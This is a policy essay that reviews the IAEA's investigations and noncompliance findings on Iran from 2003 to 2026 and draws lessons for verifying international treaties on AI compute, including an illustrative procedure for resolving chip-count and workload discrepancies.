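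The IAEA's Board also told inspectors to reconstruct the whole history of Iran's nuclear work (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council adopted six resolutions over the next four years.

### Twelve areas of possible weapons work

In November 2011 the IAEA published its evidence about possible weapons work in 12 areas, from detonators to fitting a new payload to a missile. The information came from several governments and from inspectors, and the IAEA judged it "overall, credible". The evidence indicated that Iran had run an organised programme, the AMAD Plan, which stopped in late 2003. Iran denied that such a programme had ever existed.

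According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), ten rounds of talks with Iran in 2012 and 2013 ended without agreement even on how to work together. Iran then accepted 18 practical steps. By the end of 2014 it had completed all 15 that concerned its declared programme, but by July 2015 it had completed only one of the three about possible weapons work. Iran's cooperation on routine matters was therefore a poor guide to how it would treat sensitive ones.

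In February 2012 inspectors asked to visit a building at the Parchin military complex, where they suspected Iran had installed a large chamber for explosive tests. Iran admitted them three and a half years later. In the meantime, satellite images appeared to show Iran covering the building, replacing its outer walls and part of its roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground over a wide area.

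### Five months to a final assessment

On 14 July 2015, Iran and six world powers agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The same day, Iran and the IAEA signed a road-map to resolve all outstanding issues by the end of the year. Iran had until 15 August to give written explanations, the IAEA sent its questions about them on 8 September, and experts met in Iran until mid-October. The timetable finally got inspectors into Parchin, but it also set a date for the questioning to end, whatever Iran said.

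Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, issued the final assessment on 2 December. On several points it contradicted Iran.

| Subject | Iran's answer | The IAEA's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-acting detonators | Developed for safety after accidents with explosives | Relevant to a nuclear device, but with growing civilian and conventional military uses; the first five accidents Iran listed did not fit the dates |
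| Building at Parchin | Always a store for chemicals used in explosives | Samples and satellite images did not support this |
| Computer models of a nuclear device | No such studies took place | Iran did them before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but they were incomplete |
| Metalwork for a bomb | None done for nuclear devices; Iran would not discuss similar work for other purposes | No sign of work directly traceable to designs from a secret supply network |

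The IAEA concluded that Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work on a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and that some uncoordinated work followed. The closing paragraphs of its assessment, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, add that the work did not get beyond studies and some relevant technical skills. The IAEA had no credible indication of any such work after 2009. When Amano presented the assessment, the IAEA stressed that it had also found no credible signs that Iran had diverted nuclear material to this work.

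These conclusions answered the broad question of whether Iran had worked on a weapon, but left much of the detail unknown. The IAEA had learned nothing new since 2011 about plans for a nuclear test or the system for firing a warhead. Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* objected that the IAEA had merely repeated its earlier evidence on most of the 12 issues.

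### What the Board closed

On 15 December 2015 the Board unanimously adopted the IAEA resolution *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015). The Board took note of the assessment and noted that all the road-map's activities had taken place on schedule, adding that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". It did not state in the resolution that Iran's answers were true or sufficient. Iran had sent documents, attended meetings and admitted inspectors to Parchin, and the Board asked for nothing more.

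The Board kept some ways to return to the subject. It told Amano to report at any time if he had reasonable grounds for concern, and it reaffirmed that Iran must give inspectors access. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran’s Nuclear Past, Not its Future* described the instruction to pursue future concerns as an important part of the decision. Twelve earlier resolutions, including the 2005 noncompliance finding, would end once inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the deal's first nuclear steps, which they did in January 2016. Ending the resolutions cancelled the Board's demands but did not retract the finding that Iran had broken its agreement.

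The United States and Iran welcomed the decision for different reasons. US Secretary of State Kerry (2015), in *Adoption of the IAEA Board of Governors Resolution on Iran's Nuclear Program*, said that the Board could now concentrate on verifying the deal. Tasnim's *IAEA Can Close ‘Past, Present Issues’ over Iran’s Nuclear Case Forever* (2015) reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said in October that the agency could close the dossier "once and for all". The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Finds Iran Did Weapons Work* reports that, after the vote, Najafi claimed the programme had always been peaceful because no nuclear material had been diverted. That does not follow, because much weapons research, such as testing detonators, needs no nuclear material.

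### Four undeclared places

In early 2018 Israeli agents seized a large archive on Iran's past weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented part of it on 30 April. The IAEA (2018) responded the next day by restating its 2015 conclusions. A week later President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal.

Inspectors then reviewed everything they had, and in 2019 the IAEA began asking about four places Iran had never declared. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, a report Grossi sent to the Board in February 2025, sets out what the IAEA thought had happened at each place.

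| Place | Suspected activity | Physical evidence | Status in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Drilling and chemical processing of uranium metal | None from recent visits, because Iran had levelled the site by 2004 | No longer outstanding |
| Marivan | Explosive tests in preparation for using neutron detectors | Particles of depleted uranium | No longer outstanding |
| Varamin | Small plant for processing uranium, 1999–2003 | Particles of processed uranium | Outstanding |
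| Turquzabad | Storage of nuclear material or contaminated equipment | Several kinds of uranium particle, although Iran had scraped the ground | Outstanding |

The first two places reached the same status for different reasons. In 2023 Iran gave a possible explanation for the particles at Marivan. The IAEA said it had "no additional questions" and considered the matter "no longer outstanding at this stage", according to JNS's *IAEA closes two probes into Iran nuclear program*. Iranian media reported that Iran had "resolved" it, according to TRENDS MENA's *Iran ‘resolves’ one of UN nuclear watchdog’s concerns*. But the IAEA still believed Iran had planned to use nuclear material in undeclared work there.

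The IAEA stopped asking Iran about Lavisan-Shian in January 2022 because further effort seemed unlikely to succeed. Iran was not providing enough information, it had levelled the site, and almost two decades had passed. Iran benefited from these obstacles, which its own conduct had largely created.

Iran told the IAEA that it had declared all its nuclear material and activities, and that workers had dismantled all the containers at Turquzabad on the spot. The IAEA believed that some containers had left the site intact in 2018. Iran promised information about the dismantled containers but had not supplied it by February 2025. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. Its agreement formally allowed this, but the withdrawal made inspections harder. Albright and colleagues report that Iran had also obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions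 that inspectors intended to ask. An explanation that fits the evidence is much less convincing if the state has seen the questions beforehand.

### Particles enriched to 84 per cent

The IAEA dealt with two smaller matters on technical grounds. The first arose at Fordow, an underground plant where Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. During an unannounced inspection in January 2023, inspectors found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling them. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usual for weapons. Iran said the particles resulted from "unintended fluctuations" that occurred while it was starting production at 60 per cent or changing a cylinder that fed gas to the centrifuges.

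Iran's explanation was physically plausible, because centrifuges can briefly enrich uranium beyond the intended level when the flow of gas changes. Inspectors could also look for a stock of the more enriched material, which a long production run would have left. Grossi said in March that Iran had not accumulated any. In May, after Iran had supplied more information, the IAEA said that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage.

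A short deliberate test might have left the same particles, and the undeclared change to the equipment made this possibility harder to dismiss. The IAEA's double negative was appropriate because the evidence allowed for an accident without proving one.

### The uranium accounts at Isfahan

The second matter concerned scrap from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, where Iranian scientists had secretly made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000. Iran sent metal and solid waste from the laboratory to a conversion plant at Isfahan and dissolved them there. In March 2022 inspectors checked the 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium that Iran had declared and got a different figure. In February 2024 Iran filed corrected accounts, which showed less uranium in the waste than it had declared in 2003 and 2004. The corrected accounts matched the inspectors' measurements, and the IAEA considered the discrepancy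 at Isfahan "rectified".

The correction left a gap in the laboratory's accounts. If the waste contained less uranium than Iran had once said, some of the uranium used in the experiments had to be elsewhere. In May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that measurement error could not explain the missing amount, and by September it had raised its estimate. Iran called the calculation incorrect and wanted to revise the Isfahan accounts again. The IAEA replied that the Isfahan figures were sound and that revising them would not explain the gap at the laboratory.

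A data centre could create the same problem. If it corrects a recorded delivery from 1,000 chips to 990, its own register may balance, but the sender now has to account for ten chips. The verifier should close the receiver's discrepancy and open one for the sender.

In 2011 IAEA inspectors had found a possible difference of several kilograms in the laboratory's uranium accounts. The IAEA decided in 2014 that this was within measurement uncertainty, and repeated that conclusion in its final assessment of 2015. The later measurements were probably better because dissolved uranium is easier to sample than solid waste. The 2014 judgment may have been reasonable, but it did not rule out missing uranium.

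The amount was also small. According to Albright and colleagues, the experiments produced about 10 kilograms of undeclared metal, a thousandth of the IAEA's significant quantity for natural uranium. But the IAEA believed that some of it had gone to Lavisan-Shian to make neutron sources, which help start the chain reaction in a bomb. An auditor would treat the discrepancy as material, despite its small size, because of the uranium's possible use.

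### The second finding of noncompliance

In June 2025, the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* reported the inspectors' firmer conclusion that Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had either not answered the IAEA's questions or given answers that were not technically credible. The IAEA could not tell whether the nuclear material involved was still outside safeguards.

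On 12 June the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, DW reported. Australia supported the finding, and its Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna argued in a statement that Iran had been given "abundant time and opportunity".

The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), has the same title as Grossi's report from February. In it, the Board based the finding on Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities, not directly on weapons work before 2004. It could therefore find a current breach without settling every question about the past. The Board also mentioned Lavisan-Shian, so the site still counted against Iran three years after inspectors had stopped asking about it.

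The Board postponed deciding when to send its required report to the Security Council and what to write in it. It said it supported a diplomatic solution, including talks then under way between the United States and Iran. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site.

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, writes that the finding seemed to begin a serious escalation that culminated in the strikes. The order of events does not show that the finding caused the strikes, since an operation of that size takes much longer than a day to prepare. The Board had not authorised force and had no power to. Still, the timing let Iran argue that inspectors' reports help its enemies.

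### Inspections at the end of 2026

Iran suspended cooperation after the bombing. A September 2025 agreement in Cairo restored some of it, and that November Grossi welcomed access to "almost all unaffected facilities in Tehran", as IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* reported. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution calling for full compliance, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

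The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that this war also damaged nuclear facilities. In June, the Board regretted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had not remedied its noncompliance. Inspectors could not reach a conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared. A year after its finding, the Board had still not decided on a report to the Security Council.

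By November, the most urgent question was about enriched uranium that inspectors had once been able to count. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors would normally check such material every month, but they had not verified Iran's stock since June 2025.

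*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. They had never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

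Iran says it intends to resume full safeguards, but not while the United States threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. Najafi told the Board that holding Iran responsible for the disruption confused cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented a visit.

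Iran is right that the gap began when the attacks interrupted inspections, and a government that expects more bombs has an obvious reason to conceal where its surviving material is. But its safeguards agreement does not let it suspend inspections on its own, and the longer it withholds access, the less the attacks explain the gap. The IAEA has suggested gradual technical measures, which might let Iran account for some material without revealing everything at once.

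A compute treaty could face the same difficulty because a rival could use a register of large data centres to choose targets. If a rival bombed the fictional site, inspectors would need to distinguish chips lost in the attack from chips that the operator had moved beforehand. The state might refuse to say where the remaining chips were. The verifier could then report that it had lost track of 100,000 chips without knowing whether anyone had broken the treaty.

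### Resolved, no longer outstanding and closed

The different outcomes in Iran's case are easy to confuse, especially because newspapers often call all of them "closed".

| Outcome | Who decides | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Inspectors | The evidence supports an answer | The corrected accounts at Isfahan, which the IAEA called "rectified" |
| No longer outstanding at this stage | Inspectors | They have stopped asking, but may still believe that a violation occurred | Lavisan-Shian and Marivan |
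| Closed | Governments on the Board | They have stopped considering the item | The questions about weapons work in December 2015 |

The words "at this stage" also leave inspectors free to ask again if they learn something new. Albright and colleagues report that in May 2025 the IAEA explicitly said Lavisan-Shian and Marivan were not "resolved". The 2015 road-map had set a deadline of the end of that year for resolving all outstanding issues. Amano instead produced a final assessment of them, and the Board closed the item.

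The case of the 70 chips missing from the fictional data centre could end in any of these ways. Inspectors would resolve it if they found the chips by serial number, and only then would anyone know where the chips had gone. If the operator said a contractor had crushed them, and inspectors could neither confirm nor disprove it, the matter might become no longer outstanding. If the treaty's members agreed to stop pursuing the missing chips in return for better monitoring, they would close the matter.

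### Was the closure worth it?

The best reason for closing the questions in 2015 was to secure the deal, which capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, both for 15 years. Iran also began applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places. According to RFE/RL's *IAEA Closes Decade-Long Probe Of Iran's Nuclear Program*, closing the investigation removed an important obstacle to the deal. The weapons work seemed to have ended years earlier, so a full confession would have reduced the present danger less than limits on enrichment did.

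Inspectors later used this access to investigate past activities. They took samples at Turquzabad in 2019 and at Varamin and Marivan in 2020, while Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021, after the United States withdrew from the deal, so the wider access lasted about five years. Governments had hoped it would last much longer, but closing the questions did not cause it to end.

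Critics of the closure wanted a baseline, meaning a full account of the people, equipment and material involved in the earlier work. Without one, inspectors could not easily tell whether old work had resumed or old material had moved. The Board's findings in 2025 support this concern, because they show that Iran kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, including when the Board closed the item. But inspectors might not have found it sooner if the questions had stayed open, since they had not found it in the four years before the closure.

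Another objection is that the closure rewarded delay. Iran had altered Parchin for years before letting inspectors in, and the IAEA wrote that this "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there. Two weeks later, the Board closed the item without consequences. Iran then cleared or demolished parts of other sites before or after inspectors reached them. It had already done this at Lavisan-Shian long before 2015, but the closure gave it little reason to stop.

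Closing the questions was defensible as a condition of the deal, but the Board could have been franker about what it was giving up. It could have listed the answers it considered unsatisfactory and stated that those questions would return to its agenda if the deal's limits lapsed. The Security Council had a comparable provision that allowed its earlier resolutions to come back into force, and the IAEA (2025) recorded that the Council's earlier requests to inspectors applied again from 28 September 2025. The Board's resolution had no such provision for the unanswered questions.

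A similar bargain over AI could be harder to justify. The IAEA had concluded that Iran's weapons work did not get beyond studies and technical preparation, so limits on enrichment could still keep it from building a bomb. A state that had secretly completed a forbidden training run would already have the model. Closing the file in return for limits on its future computing would let it keep what it had gained by cheating.

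## A step-by-step procedure for a compute discrepancy

The IAEA has been questioning Iran for more than twenty years. A verifier of AI compute would have far less time. At its ordinary pace, the fictional data centre would need about nine hours to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Proposals for AI treaties therefore set short deadlines, but they leave out much of the procedure between the first question and a verdict.

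### What the AI proposals provide

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state with a concern notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and answer within five days. The drafters adapted this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, a note on the clause, explains that digital developments spread quickly and that even five days may be too long.

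If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can ask the treaty's Executive Council to adjudicate and can request a challenge inspection. The inspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions.

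But the Council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. *Article X*, an earlier version of the inspection clause, required a majority instead of consensus, but that difference would matter only in a larger council.

Instead of waiting for a ruling, a state with "credible evidence" that another state is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty may take "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes. The drafters intend these as a last resort and hope that short deadlines will persuade states to wait, but a state that expects its rival to veto the ruling has little reason to do so.

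Automatic triggers would remove part of this problem. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an article from an April 2026 research event, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. They argue that governments don't use formal challenge inspections when the suspected state has a powerful patron, so an anomaly in the monitoring data should trigger an inspection without any government having to accuse another.

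Calibrating these triggers would be difficult, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave it to later work. If the verifier tested 100 honest sites every quarter with a two-sigma limit, about nine a year would appear to have used too much compute. Inspecting them all would take nearly half of the 20 challenge inspections a year that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows in one country. A three-sigma limit would flag only about one of the 100 sites every two years, but it would miss more cheating.

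Daley wants a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as enhanced inspection or suspended access to each other's markets, but gives no deadlines for them. Baker and colleagues come closest to a full sequence. They start with a request for clarification, then move to a focused investigation with larger samples from the suspicious area, and then to more intrusive checks, precautionary pauses and partial penalties.

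Cankaya wants agreed levels of disclosure that end in a verdict of error or malice, but treats the meaning of "investigation" as partly political and leaves it out of scope. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed the technical measures in eight proposals but not the institutions that would resolve disputes. The dispute clause in the draft by Scher and colleagues does not set a deadline for the Council or a standard of proof, and it provides no way to end a case that nobody can resolve.

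### An illustrative procedure

The illustrative procedure below combines elements of these proposals and older treaties. No state has agreed to it, and the deadlines are guesses.

| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Burden of proof | Interim measures | Way back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | Any mismatch that a person or sensor notices | 1 day | None yet | None | A gap within the tolerance stays in the running total |
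| 2. Recheck | A gap outside the tolerance, or a missing item | 3 days | The verifier shows that its count or instrument is sound | Both sides keep the raw readings | The verifier corrects its own mistake |
| 3. Correction window | The operator finds the error before the verifier asks | Runs alongside steps 1 and 2 | The operator documents the old and new entries | The chips concerned stay off and under seal | The verifier confirms the correction |
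| 4. Clarification request | The mismatch survives the recheck | 5 days | The state explains it, with evidence | The state deletes no records and moves no similar chips; disputed groups of more than 500 chips go off | The evidence supports the answer |
| 5. Managed access | The answer needs checking on site, or never came | Entry in 1 day, results in 7 | The state gives access or an equally good substitute | Inspectors watch the exits | Inspectors find the chips or confirm the records |
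| 6. Expert panel | Doubt remains, or the state refuses access | 14 days | Each side supports its own claims | The panel can extend, reduce or lift any measure | The panel finds an innocent cause more likely |
| 7. Decision by the parties | The panel reports a probable breach, or cannot tell | 10 days | The accuser shows that a breach is more likely than not | Existing measures continue for up to 90 days | The parties settle, close the case or agree on extra monitoring |

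The recheck protects the state from the verifier's mistakes. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) describes software for monitoring supercomputers. In one test, a GPU server's power use rose from 690 watts at idle to bursts near 915, which one part of the software scored at 2.6 sigma. The software raised no alarm because a routine job had just started and the physical readings were normal. In another test, an extra 130 watts on an idle server triggered a critical alert because no job explained the increase. Under a treaty, the verifier would need job records that the operator could not alter, or a cheating operator could invent a job to explain the power use.

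Failed checks of job records need to be sorted by type before anyone questions the state. Cankaya says an operator fails outright if it cannot produce data that match the digital fingerprint it sent earlier. If the data match but a rerun gives a different result, the cause could be a false description or a technical fault. The two sides' own computers might also produce different results for the rerun. It seems fair that the state should explain missing data at once, but that the verifier should test its own equipment first when a rerun fails. The verifier could also cheat by deliberately causing faults, each of which can reveal one bit of information about the state's data. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on how many faults are acceptable.

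An expert panel would be unusual in a treaty between two rivals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties to inspect each other 95 per cent of the time, but they think that findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The panel could publish its conclusions and their uncertainty but keep its methods secret, as Daley suggests for sensitive tests of verification systems.

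#### Switching off the disputed chips

The procedure takes 40 days if every step runs to its deadline. At 30 per cent utilisation, about 960 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in that time. The 500-chip limit in step 4 leaves a margin for chips that run more efficiently.

Some of the AI proposals go further. According to MIRI's summary, the draft treaty requires a facility to shut down if nobody can verify what its chips are doing. When other methods give no assurance, Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback is to power the chips off and check continuously that they stay off.

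Closing a whole site over every doubt would be very expensive. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, the fictional site would lose $4.8 million for each day it was closed. The nine honest sites with false alarms would together lose about $1.7 billion if each closed for 40 days. The procedure therefore switches off only the disputed chips. The verifier could also pay for the time lost to a false alarm, which would give it a reason to be careful. Operators already have a similar reason to keep good records, because a focused investigation is costly for them too, as Baker and colleagues point out.

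Powering down chips does not help when the chips are missing or the work has finished. In those cases, interim measures can only protect the evidence.

### First run: the state opens its records

On day 0, inspectors at the fictional site count 70 fewer chips than the state declared. The verifier's estimate of computing from the electricity meters is one standard deviation above the declared amount. The state declared 60 per cent of its chip-time as training, but the approved training runs account for only 45 per cent.

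The power gap is within the tolerance, so the verifier logs it and takes no further action. A second team recounts the chips and gets the same result. The state cannot use the correction window for the missing chips because inspectors found the shortage themselves, and it does not use the window for the workloads. On day 4 the verifier sends a clarification request about the chips and the workloads.

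The state acknowledges the request the next day and answers on day 9. It says that staff filed customer work under training by mistake, and it reclassifies the 15 per cent as inference. It also gives access to the January job records and provides the shipping papers for the chips. On day 10 inspectors visit a repair firm named in the papers and find chips with all 70 serial numbers in a crate that the firm had logged under another customer's order.

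The verifier then reruns 103 random pieces of the disputed work. One fails, which is about as many as rounding would cause, and its results vary when the verifier repeats it. The verifier accepts the new label.

The state also volunteers the meter readings from its cooling plant. Cooling used 28 per cent of the electricity, but the verifier had assumed 20 per cent. Correcting this lowers the verifier's estimate from 2.6 × 10^26 to 2.34 × 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly the declared figure. By day 16 the inspectors have resolved all three mismatches, and the case does not go to the panel.

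### Second run: the state delays and changes its story

The mismatches and questions are the same, but this time the state does not acknowledge the request, and day 9 passes without an answer. Inspectors arrive on day 10, but guards keep them out until day 12.

The state then reclassifies the 15 per cent as inference and says a storage failure destroyed the records for 3 of the 15 percentage points. Maintenance logs show that the storage system was working. The state now says a customer asked it to delete the records but will not name the customer, and the 70 chips are still missing.

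The records for the other 12 percentage points pass the reruns. This is weak evidence of innocence, because a state hiding a forbidden run would probably lose that run's records and keep the rest.

The state also keeps its cooling data secret, so the power gap stays in the log. If the same error recurs for three more quarters, and the verifier wrongly treats the quarterly errors as independent, the yearly gap will reach two sigma. The state will then face a formal question about a gap it could have explained with its own meter readings.

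### How conduct shifts the odds

Bayes' rule shows how far each piece of evidence should change the verifier's opinion:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the state is hiding training ÷ chance of it if the state is honest).

The calculation starts from the earlier example of 1,000 declarations, in which 10 of the 35 late corrections hid training. The odds of hidden training are therefore 10 to 25, or 0.4. Suppose that 15 per cent of sites that hide training are missing this many chips, compared with 10 per cent of honest sites. The shortage then multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 0.6, a probability of 38 per cent.

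The power gap barely changes the odds that the site omitted a run. A site that had left a 10^24 FLOP run out of its declaration would be only 1.04 times as likely as an honest one to show a gap of exactly one sigma.

The state's conduct has a much larger effect. The percentages in the table are invented, and real ones would have to come from experience that no verifier yet has.

| Run | Evidence | Chance if hiding training | Chance if honest | Odds multiply by |
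|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Records arrive on time | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| First | Sampled jobs pass the rerun | 20% | 95% | 0.21 |
| First | All 70 chips turn up | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Second | Records arrive late | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Second | Some records are missing | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Second | The state changes its explanation | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Second | The 70 chips stay missing | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |

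The probability that the state is hiding training falls from 38 to about 1 per cent in the first run and rises to 97 per cent in the second.

The 97 per cent figure is too high. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, but a single badly run records office could cause the delay, the missing records and the muddled explanations. If the verifier counts all three as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 4, the probability falls to 81 per cent.

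The starting probability also matters. A friendly government that began at 5 per cent instead of 38 would reach only 27 per cent on the same evidence. If the standard is the balance of probabilities, it would find no violation while the government that began at 38 would find one, though both did the arithmetic correctly. Iraq changed its story but had no hidden stocks, which is a reason to keep the likelihood ratios for bad conduct modest.

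The panel's report on day 30 should separate proven facts from estimates. The state did not keep records that the treaty presumably required, and its first explanation is inconsistent with the maintenance logs. The panel can still only estimate how likely it is that the state trained a forbidden model. By day 40 the parties could formally note the record-keeping breach, count the 3 percentage points as training, and double the sampling rate at the site for a year.

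### When training is faster than the procedure

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows 36 hours for an acknowledgement, and the fictional site could complete almost four runs at the draft's ceiling in that time. Discovering a run after it has finished is of limited use. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the parameters of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, so people can copy them easily, and a state may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few.

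The 40-day procedure would be more useful with a higher ceiling. The site would need 39 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, about as long as the procedure, and more than a year for 10^27. Under a ceiling of 10^24, the pause has to come before the questions because the site could reach the ceiling long before the procedure ends.

A pause that early would have to be automatic, and small enough that false alarms do little harm. Suppose monitoring software switches off a server for a day whenever one of its jobs fails a check. With eight chips to a server, each pause costs $384 at $2 per chip-hour. With several million jobs a day and one false alarm per million jobs, the total cost of false alarms would be trivial. The operator could replace a paused server with a spare, so repeated failures in the same job should stop the whole job. These pauses would not affect chips at an undeclared site, which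 the verifier would first have to find.

### Access and secrets

An honest state might refuse access because the disputed chips also do military work. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where computers could check a state's records without showing them to the other side. Baker and colleagues would normally let such checks reveal only whether the state had complied, but would allow more detail during an investigation. Limiting the output to a few kilobytes would stop anyone from stealing a one-terabyte model, though those kilobytes could still contain an algorithm or a little training data.

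Small disclosures can also reveal sensitive information when combined. Daley warns that even aggregate reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, especially if a rival stores the data and analyses them later with better AI. States worried about such leaks will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads their rivals to demand more access. Daley proposes letting the inspected state check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed, and expects this to slow the cycle but not end it.

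The treaty could also let a state choose between opening the disputed chips to inspectors and switching them off. An inspected shutdown would let an innocent state protect its secrets, but Barnett regards it as a last resort because the state gives up the economic benefits of running the chips. The choice only makes sense when the dispute is about current work, since switching off a chip doesn't reveal what it did earlier.

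### When a powerful state says no

Even carefully negotiated treaties often cannot force the parties to settle a dispute. *Article VI*, a Federation of American Scientists commentary on the nuclear test-ban treaty, points out that nothing in that treaty lets its council or conference impose a settlement. An AI treaty between rivals would probably have the same limit, but it could specify what happens when they deadlock.

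The accused state can block an inspection that needs everyone's approval. If inspections and seals instead start automatically on agreed evidence, and the parties need consensus to stop them, they stay in place during a deadlock. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar default for challenge inspections. A hostile rival could abuse this default to keep an honest site's chips switched off, so the interim measures in step 7 expire after 90 days.

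No voting rule can force a state to grant access. If a powerful state refuses, the procedure at least gives other governments a dated record of what the state refused. The graduated consequences that Daley suggests would also give them options short of the military action that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows.

### Cases that nobody can attribute

Cankaya wants every investigation to conclude that the discrepancy was either error or malice, but sometimes the evidence needed to decide no longer exists. The fictional operator scrapped 60 failed chips and kept no proof. The chips may well have been worthless, but inspectors can no longer test them. The procedure therefore needs a third outcome, in which the panel reports that it cannot tell.

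That outcome can still have consequences for the state. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, broken or discarded chips count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. The 60 chips would therefore stay on the register, and the state would remain responsible for them without anyone having to decide whether it had lied.

Baker and colleagues suggest applying part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability, so that a state cannot commit a serious violation through many doubtful incidents. If each unexplained loss drew a fifth of the full penalty, five losses would draw the same penalty as one proven violation. A careless but honest state would face these penalties too. Extra inspections would be fairer than sanctions, because they would burden an honest state less and inspectors might even find the chips.
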